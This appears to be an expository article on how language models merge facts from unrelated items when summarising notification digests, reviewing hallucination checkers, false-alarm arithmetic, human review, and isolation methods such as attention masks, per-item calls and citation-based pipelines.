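Checkers with similar balanced accuracy can differ in how many unsupported claims they accept. Do Rosario and Atef had Jev and GPT-6 Astra judge the same 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact, 198 of which were unsupported. Their balanced accuracy was within 0.6 points of each other, but Jev accepted 46 of the unsupported claims and Astra accepted 28, or 26 with more reasoning effort. For keeping composite claims out of a digest, the number of unsupported claims a checker accepts matters more than its balanced accuracy.

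#### Swapped names and details

Hobbs and Hinson's results on long news articles come closest to showing how checkers handle conflation. The summaries there are several sentences long and typically right except for one detail. A commercial decision model that read each summary as a whole caught 21 of the 57 unsupported ones. GauntletScore, which combines that model with two others and also checks the parts of a claim separately, caught 33. Most of the summaries that only GauntletScore caught swapped two sides, gave a wrong time or quantity, or named a writer the article never mentions.

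Swapping two sides is much like swapping two Kleins, so this is a reason to check a digest piece by piece. But 33 out of 57 is only 58%, the sample is small, and AI agents read the errors and sorted them into types.

The instructions also matter. Before publication, Do Rosario and Atef noticed that they had told Jev to reject claims with a wrong name but hadn't told Astra to do the same. They fixed the prompt and ran Astra again, because swapped names make up a large share of the unsupported claims in LLM-AggreFact's older summarisation datasets. They don't report a separate detection rate for swapped names.

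*ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find a wrong term that had replaced the right one in an answer to a science question, such as "RNA" for "DNA". GPT-4o located it 47% of the time. GPT-4o is an older model and had no source text to compare with the answer, so a newer model checking a digest against its sources should find swaps more easily.

Checkers that look for invented names or dates are of little use against conflation errors. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) acknowledges that a sentence stating a wrong relationship between real things contains no single false entity to detect. "Mayor Klein resigns over betting" is an example.

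#### The hardest summaries

FaithBench is a set of deliberately hard cases, including the merged "Hourglass" song and album. The best checker that Bao and colleagues tested on it had a balanced accuracy of 58%. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, left out the borderline cases and tested newer judges. The best of these, OpenAI's o3-mini, reached 69%.

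Tamber and colleagues then showed the judge nine other summaries of the same passage, with the errors that people had marked in them. This raised o3-mini's score to 84%, a large gain. But the method needs human-labelled summaries of the same text, and nobody has labelled summaries of the alerts on a given person's phone.

They also compared checking a summary as a whole with checking its claims one at a time. MiniCheck averaged 73.5% over four datasets on whole summaries and 71.2% on separate claims, but on FaithBench it scored 55.7% on whole summaries and 60.1% on separate claims. Splitting a summary therefore doesn't reliably improve checking, perhaps because a claim loses some context when a program cuts it out. The procedure above restores some of that context by grouping the facts again, but whether this is enough is an open question.

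#### Claims that need several sources

There is less evidence on claims that draw on more than one source. Godbole and Jia found that checkers were biased against text that combines distant parts of a source, as well as against paraphrase. Checkers might also be biased against a sentence that correctly combines the first and last abstracts of a long digest.

Pavlíček and colleagues mixed the right evidence for 300 claims with passages written for other claims, creating a mixture that resembles a batch of unrelated items. A 9-billion-parameter judge model got 186 claims right, while a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family got only 156. Larger models withheld a verdict much more often, and the verdicts they gave were no more reliable. When checking a digest, such cautious models would flag more sentences that are correct.

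### Why most flags are wrong

Even a good checker will raise mostly false alarms if conflation errors are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 summary sentences contain conflation errors, and a checker catches 80% of those sentences and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. It catches 16 of the 20 and misses four. It also flags 49 of the 980 sound sentences, so only 16 of the 65 flags a reviewer gets, about a quarter, are correct.

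In general, if a share *p* of sentences is merged, and the checker catches a share *s* of those and flags a share *f* of the sound ones, then

share of flags that are right = *ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is small, the share of correct flags depends far more on *f* than on *s*. Catching all 20 merged sentences would raise it only from 25% to 29%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 40%.

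Real checkers differ widely in *f*. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Sol and a decision model from Perplexity on 2,675 responses that should have agreed with a source text. Both had a balanced accuracy of about 82.7%. GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% of the faulty responses and flagged 28.8% of the correct ones. Perplexity's model missed 31.5% and flagged 3.2%. The table applies these rates, and GauntletScore's averages from LLM-AggreFact, to the same 1,000 sentences.

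| Checker | Merged sentences caught (of 20) | Sound sentences flagged (of 980) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 19 | 282 | 6% |
| Perplexity's decision model | 14 | 31 | 30% |
| GauntletScore | 15 | 177 | 8% |

These figures are only illustrative, because the rates come from other texts and cover every kind of unsupported claim. They still show that no single checker is best for every use. A hospital that sends out digests of patient notes might accept 282 false alarms to catch 19 merged sentences, but few people would want a phone that hides more than a quarter of its correct summaries.

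*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* reports an audit of 606 flagged instances, of which 284 were real errors and 235 were the checker's mistakes. The rest were due to differences between sources or versions. Cases flagged in all four arms of the experiment were real errors 56% of the time, compared with 26% for those flagged in only one.

The same arithmetic distorts error rates that come from automatic checkers. In the invented example, anyone who simply counted flags would report that 6.5% of sentences were merged, when the true figure is 2%. If *s* and *f* are known, one can correct for this:

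true share = (flagged share − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*) = (0.065 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02.

But the correction is sensitive to *f*. If *f* were really 4%, the same 65 flags would imply about 33 merged sentences instead of 20. This is a reason for caution about automatic leaderboards such as Vectara's. Hobbs and Hinson report that in October 2026 Vectara's leaderboard put the hallucination rates of the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI at 6.5–19.2%.

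### What a human reader adds

A person still has to decide which of the 65 flags are right. Chiang and Lee's fact-checkers took three to five minutes to check a paragraph of about 21 facts, or roughly 9 to 14 seconds per fact. At that pace, if each summary sentence has three facts, checking the 65 flagged sentences would take about 30 to 45 minutes, and checking all 1,000 would take 7 to 12 hours.

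The checker missed four merged sentences, so a reviewer who judged every flag correctly would reduce the share of merged sentences from 2% to 0.4%. Real reviewers make mistakes. Pairs of Chiang and Lee's fact-checkers agreed on 74–85% of facts, depending on the model that wrote the paragraph. If a reviewer recognised only three-quarters of the 16 correctly flagged sentences as merged, eight merged sentences would remain.

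Experts also disagree at first. Most of the people who labelled FaithBench specialised in hallucination detection, but when they worked independently, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance. After they discussed their disagreements, agreement rose to 0.75 for clear cases, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Many of the first-round disagreements were errors that one annotator had overlooked, which is a good reason to have two people check anything important.

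Models can help reviewers by setting out the arguments for and against a claim. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one copy of Llama 3.1 wrote an argument that a summary sentence was faithful, another wrote an argument that it wasn't, and a third reviewed both. Human annotators saw the arguments and the review, with references to the relevant source sentences, before choosing a label. Two experts checked samples, and their agreement with the labels, measured as balanced accuracy, was 92.8%, compared with 80.1% for an earlier dataset whose annotators saw no such debate. The two datasets contain different summaries, which may account for part of the gap.

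Explanations can also mislead. Pavlíček and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which readers who saw a convincing but wrong explanation did worse than readers who saw none. Showing the retrieved passages was safer in that experiment. A tool for checking digests should therefore show the flagged sentence next to the original alerts. With alerts A and B side by side, a reviewer can see within seconds that Osten has two Kleins.

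## Keeping items apart while summarising

Developers can prevent some conflation errors by limiting what the model reads while it writes about each item. The table lists the main methods from weakest to strongest separation, followed by a common second step that undoes the separation.

| Method | What the model can read while writing about one item | Can facts from two items end up in one sentence? |
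|---|---|---|
| Clear delimiters and instructions | All items and everything written so far | Yes |
| One labelled output per item | All items and everything written so far | Yes, if a fact lands under the wrong label |
| Attention mask over items and outputs | That item and its own output | No |
| One call per item | That item and its own output | No |
| One call per item, then a rewrite into one text | The summaries of all items | Yes |

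No published trial appears to compare these methods on digests of unrelated items by counting composite claims. The evidence comes from classification, question answering and summaries of related documents.

### Delimiters and labels

The simplest method is to mark where each item begins and ends, and to tell the model to treat the items separately. In *Low-Latency Semantic Processing with Optimal Prompt-Level Batching*, Qu, Madden and Li (2026) tested several formats with five commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on tasks such as judging film reviews and extracting clauses from contracts. Accuracy did not differ statistically whether the documents were separated with JSON, Markdown or bullet points, or whether the instruction came before or after them.

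All three formats mark the boundaries between items, so the trial doesn't show how much worse a model does without marked boundaries. It does suggest that a developer who already numbers the items would gain little from a more elaborate format.

On three of the five tasks, accuracy also stayed flat as the number of documents per prompt rose from one to 100, and Qu and colleagues conclude that other documents in the prompt don't confuse the models. But they don't report how many individual answers changed, and Xie and Alanwar found that many can change while accuracy stays the same, even when the prompt tells the model to judge each item on its own. Taking a majority vote on answers from several orderings of the batch helped only partly in Xie and Alanwar's study, and it would be harder to apply to summaries, because differently worded sentences have no obvious majority.

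Asking for one labelled line per item is a somewhat stronger measure. The coach's alert is still in the model's context when it writes the mayor's line, but the two no longer have to fit into one sentence. Gemini 2.5 Flash listed 1.9% of features under the wrong document, which suggests that such mistakes are fairly rare even with 40 similar documents.

Labels also reduce the number of comparisons needed to check a digest. A program can compare line B with item B alone, so a digest of 25 items needs 25 comparisons instead of the 625 it would take to compare every line with every item.

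### Masks that hide the other items

An attention mask stops the model from seeing the other items while it works on one. In *Intra-Prompt Parallel Decoding for Common-Context Question Answering*, Glavas, Vedula and colleagues (2026) put several documents and questions in one prompt and had the model answer all the questions at once, each as if it were the only one. Their aim was speed, but the method also separates the items completely.

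The program labels every token with the item it belongs to, using 0 for the shared instruction. With one question per item, the rule is that a token *q* may draw on a token *k* only if

*k* comes no later than *q*, and item(*k*) = item(*q*) or item(*k*) = 0.

For all other pairs, the program sets the attention score to minus infinity. A token's weight is proportional to the exponential of its score, so the hidden tokens get a weight of zero. When the model writes about the Osten fire, it can read the instruction, the fire alert and its own sentence so far, but not the item about the hospital's 30 beds. Each item also gets the position numbers it would have if it came directly after the instruction, so its place in the batch has no effect.

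The answers should in theory be identical to those from separate calls, and 91–100% of them were, depending on the model and the test. Glavas and colleagues attribute the differences to rounding in the computer's arithmetic, which doesn't mix facts between items. The correct answers averaged six tokens or fewer, so rounding would probably change longer summaries more often.

Using such a mask requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial services don't provide. With only one question per document, as in a digest, the mask was also never faster than separate calls that reuse stored work on the shared text, though it usually was with many questions per document.

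#### Masks that only cover the reading

Other masks, including the one that Li and colleagues tested on LongBench, hide the items from each other only while the model reads them. Ma, Wang and Lan (2024) found in *Block-Attention for Efficient Prefilling* that retraining can make up for the accuracy lost with such a mask. Without retraining, the mask lowered the average accuracy of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on four question-answering tests from 66.1% to 49.9%. After retraining, the model reached 70.0%, close to the 71.3% of an ordinary version trained on the same data.

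Models can learn to read passages separately with little downside. But they can still access every passage when they write their answers, so they could combine details from different items, as in "Mayor Klein resigns over betting".

Items can even merge if no copy of the model ever sees two of them. Corallo and Papotti (2026), in *Parallel Context-of-Experts Decoding for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, run one copy of a model for each document. At every step, each copy *k* gives each possible next token *v* a score *s*ₖ(*v*), adjusted for how relevant its document is. The program then picks

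next token = the *v* with the highest *s*ₖ(*v*) over all copies *k*,

and all copies continue from that token. This suits their purpose, because many of their questions require facts from several documents. In Osten, however, the copy that reads item A could write "Mayor Klein resigns over" and the copy that reads item B could add "betting".

Corallo and Papotti also tested their method with each relevant document placed among two random ones. On the test's only summarising task, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 22.9 with their method and 22.0 with all three documents in one prompt. On one set of questions that needed several documents, their method raised the score from 56.3 to 62.6. The random documents seem to have done little harm to the summaries, but the summary score doesn't measure how often the model wrongly combined details from different documents.

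### One call per item

A developer can get the same isolation from any model by making a separate call for each item. The prompt with the fire alert doesn't mention the hospital, so the model can't take the number 30 from the hospital item. The model can still misread the alert, confuse two people within it, or add something from its training. The closest trial is the desktop logging study, in which Yin and colleagues got much better recall with separate memories than with a shared one.

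Isolation can also lead readers to conflate items. If a model sees only item A, which doesn't mention the other Klein in Osten, it may write "Klein resigns over housing vote". The call for item B may return "Klein gets betting ban". Both lines are faithful to their items, but someone who reads them together will probably think they are about one person.

The instruction should therefore ask for full names and roles in every line. In Lee and colleagues' results with ambiguous names, the models usually kept the facts straight when they wrote out the full names.

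#### The second step

Summarising each item in a separate call prevents merging only as long as the summaries stay separate. If a model then rewrites the five one-line summaries as a single notification, all the facts are in one prompt again. The summaries may also have left out details that distinguished the items, such as the names "Marta" and "Daniel".

Some systems deliberately remove the boundaries between items. *A Training-Free Mixture-of-Agents Framework for Multi-Document Summarization* (Vuong, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that summarises a set of documents in three different ways, then has a model fuse the results into one text without labels or bullet points. This suits documents on one topic, where readers want continuous prose, but in a digest of unrelated items it would remove the only marks that show where one story ends and the next begins.

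Researchers have studied the second step mostly on long documents. In hierarchical merging, a model summarises each part of a document, then merges neighbouring summaries until only one is left. Ou and Lapata (2025) warn in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* that repeated merging can amplify hallucinations. They tested a version that also gives the model key sentences from the original text at every merge.

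They checked the claims in the summaries of one novel by hand. The novel fully supported 59.1% of the claims after ordinary merging and 72.7% when the model saw the key sentences again. The percentages would fit summaries of only 22 claims each, which would make the difference three claims. Automatic scores also rose, but only from 42.2 to 45.6 for 194 books and from 48.2 to 49.7 for 151 sets of court documents.

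A summary written in one go, without merging, scored 60.0% on the same novel, almost the same as ordinary merging. The example shows that letting the model see the source again helps, but not that merging added errors. Sections of a novel also share characters and a plot, so many of the connections between them are correct.

A digest of unrelated items doesn't need a model for the second step. Ordinary code can join the finished lines with semicolons or line breaks, and because it only copies text, it can't move the betting ban from one Klein to the other.

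### Writing from chosen evidence

If readers need connected sentences, a system can select source passages before it writes. In *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), a model copies out the relevant passages, groups those that belong in the same sentence, and writes each sentence from its group. The passages then serve as the sentence's citations.

When summaries of several news articles cited short passages, annotators took 22 seconds per check to decide whether the citations supported the text, and 47 seconds when the summaries cited whole documents. But the short passages fully supported only 79.9% of the sentences, compared with 89.3% for whole documents. The model sometimes added details that weren't in the chosen passages, mostly from the surrounding text.

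#### How CAMS works

CAMS, the system by Guan that merges equivalent claims from different documents, uses short claims instead of passages. It works in six steps:

1. **Extract claims.** A model breaks each document into claims that make sense on their own, and copies out a quote that supports each one.
2. **Locate the quotes.** Ordinary code searches the document for each quote and stores its position. It accepts close matches, and drops the claim if it finds none.
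3. **Cluster.** The program groups claims that mean the same thing, even if they come from different documents. It also marks claims that contradict each other.
4. **Select.** The program picks clusters that are important, well supported by their own quotes and not repetitive.
5. **Write.** A model turns the chosen clusters into sentences and ends each sentence with the identifiers of the clusters it used, such as g3 and g7.
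6. **Verify.** A checking model tests whether the located passages entail the sentence and every atomic fact in it. If not, the system tries up to two repairs and then deletes the sentence.

For the mayor's alert, the first step might produce the claim "Marta Klein resigned as mayor of Osten over a housing vote", together with the quoted words of the alert. The code locates the quote, rather than the model, because models often miscount positions. In a sample, the code located 97% of the quotes, but in 4% of cases it found the right words in the wrong place.

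Guan compared CAMS with Attribute First and with an end-to-end model, which writes the summary and its citations in one call:

| | End-to-end model | Attribute First | CAMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation precision | 59 | 76 | 84 |
| Claims that people judged fully supported | 68% | 82% | 89% |
| Time for a person to check one claim | 31 seconds | 14 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Time to produce one summary | 10 seconds | 28 seconds | 75 seconds |
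| Relative cost | 1 | 2.5 | 8 |

Three annotators judged 255 claims from each system without knowing which system had produced them. Shorter citations in general accounted for most of the time they saved, since Attribute First had already cut the time from 31 to 14 seconds.

Attribute First did better on support than the competing method in this test, but worse in Slobodkin and colleagues' own test. One likely reason is that the competing method cited whole documents in their test but only passages in this one, and a whole document is more likely than a passage to contain the supporting detail.

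CAMS takes 65 seconds longer than the end-to-end model but saves a reader 22 seconds per claim checked, so it saves time overall once the reader checks three claims. That could be worthwhile for a digest of patient notes or legal filings. Hardly anyone checks the claims in a phone notification, and Guan doesn't recommend the system for text that people only skim.

#### What CAMS guarantees

CAMS guarantees that every sentence points to a real passage in a source, even if the models make mistakes, because ordinary code stores the links and deletes any sentence without a valid identifier. When Guan had the system write first and look for citations afterwards, precision was still 79, but 11% of the sentences had no citation.

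The guarantee doesn't cover whether the passage supports the sentence. For 11% of the claims, the annotators decided that the passage didn't fully support the sentence. The model may have misread the passage, for example, or the checking model may have approved a sentence it should have rejected.

Models also make errors when they try to make each claim understandable on its own, because they have to fill in missing names, places and times. The model got these wrong in 12% of the sampled claims. In a digest, such a mistake could attach the wrong first name to "Klein".

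#### How clustering could merge unrelated claims

Clustering is probably the riskiest step for a mixed batch, because it is meant to combine material from different items. The two-way entailment check raised its precision from 71% to 90% on news articles about shared events, but one merged pair in ten was still wrong.

Clustering claims by entailment can merge different events, because the same statement can describe both. Suppose two alerts from different towns both read "Fire at chemical plant injures 12". Each entails the other, so the program would treat the two fires as one. Adding the town's name to each claim would prevent this, but only if the alerts include it. Wrong merges should still be less likely among unrelated items, which contain fewer similar claims.

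The writing step can also join items, because a sentence may draw on several clusters. "Varga recalls baby food after fire" could cite both the recall and the fire, and the checking model would have to detect that neither passage supports "after". For unrelated items, a developer could require all the identifiers for one subject to come from the same item.

It may be simpler to leave out clustering. In Guan's tests, leaving it out lowered three automatic faithfulness scores by only 0.02 each, on a scale from 0 to 1. For facts reported in several documents, the share of sources recovered also fell from 64% to 31%, but a digest of unrelated items has no such facts.

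Clustering is much more useful when items overlap and disagree. On the 245 news stories in DiverseSumm, CAMS reported 61% of the conflicts between sources, compared with 22% for Attribute First and 18% for the end-to-end model. It attributed each side to the right source with 73% accuracy, compared with 55% for Attribute First. If two colleagues gave different deadlines in a batch of work messages about one project, a reader would need to know that they disagreed and who gave which deadline.

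### What separate calls cost

Separate calls use more tokens mainly because the model has to read the instruction again for every item. If the instruction has 2,000 tokens and there are 25 items of 60 tokens each, the model reads 51,500 input tokens in separate calls and 3,500 in a single call.

| Method | Input | Equivalent tokens at full price |
|---|---|---|
| One call for all items | 2,000 + 25 × 60 | 3,500 |
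| One call per item | 25 × (2,000 + 60) | 51,500 |
| One call per item, with caching | 2,060 + 24 × (200 + 60) | 8,300 |

The last row assumes the provider uses *prefix caching*, meaning it stores the model's work on the beginning of a prompt and reuses it for other prompts with the same beginning. The instruction therefore has to come before the item. The example assumes cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, so 2,000 cached tokens cost as much as 200 ordinary ones. Discounts vary between providers and models, so a developer should use the current figure.

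In general, for *n* items, an instruction of *I* tokens and a cached price that is a fraction *c* of the full price,

extra cost of separate calls = (*n* − 1) × *c* × *I*.

Here the extra cost is 24 × 0.1 × 2,000 = 4,800 tokens with caching and 48,000 tokens without it (*c* = 1). The input cost of complete separation is therefore about 2.4 times that of a single call with caching, and almost 15 times without it.

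Caching usually requires a minimum length, which Qu and colleagues give as 1,024 tokens for GPT models. A 200-token instruction would be too short to cache, but 25 calls with it would use only 6,500 tokens at full price, compared with 8,300 for the long instruction with caching. Shortening the instruction may therefore save more than caching it.

The time calls take can matter more than their price. Qu and colleagues measured a fixed delay of roughly 0.4 to 1.7 seconds per call, depending on the model and the task, so 25 calls in a row add 10 to 42 seconds. An app can avoid most of the wait by sending the calls at the same time, although the first call has to process the instruction before the others can reuse it.

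Qu and colleagues recommend eight documents per call as a compromise, which achieved 89% of the possible time savings in the median case. In a digest, each item would still share a call with seven others. Xie and Alanwar found that verdicts already changed with five items in a prompt, so small batches save time but don't isolate the items.

### When a plain list is better

A list is usually better than a merged sentence for unrelated items. The baby food recall doesn't help a reader understand the betting ban, so a sentence that covers both adds only connecting words.

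Slobodkin and colleagues measured how much better a model connects its sentences when it can see the ones it has already written. About 30% of 113 sentences fitted the text better than versions written without that context. In 23%, references to people or things mentioned earlier were clearer, and in 7% the linking words were better. A list needs neither kind of connection, and both can go wrong in a digest, where "he" could mean someone from the previous item and "after" could connect a fire with an unrelated recall.

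They also criticise an earlier system because its output resembles a bulleted list with one fact per bullet. That criticism is fair for an article about a single event, but such a list is the ideal output for the five Osten alerts.

A list takes up more space, which is a problem on a phone. If only two lines fit, the app can show two items and add "3 more". Readers can then see that items are missing, but nothing would show them that a summary had wrongly joined two items.

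Merged sentences are better when several items report the same event. Three alerts about the Varga fire could become "Plant fire that began in storage hall injures 12", followed by separate lines for the other stories. The app would have to group the alerts by event first, and a grouping mistake could put alerts about both Kleins together.

A system that summarises alerts should keep the originals so that someone can undo a wrong merge. *MELD* (2026), a protocol for combining the stored knowledge of several AI agents, links merged claims without deleting the originals. In tests, its rate of false merges was 1.3%. The software can correct a false merge later, but can't detect it by itself. A phone could similarly open the original alerts when the user taps a line of the summary.
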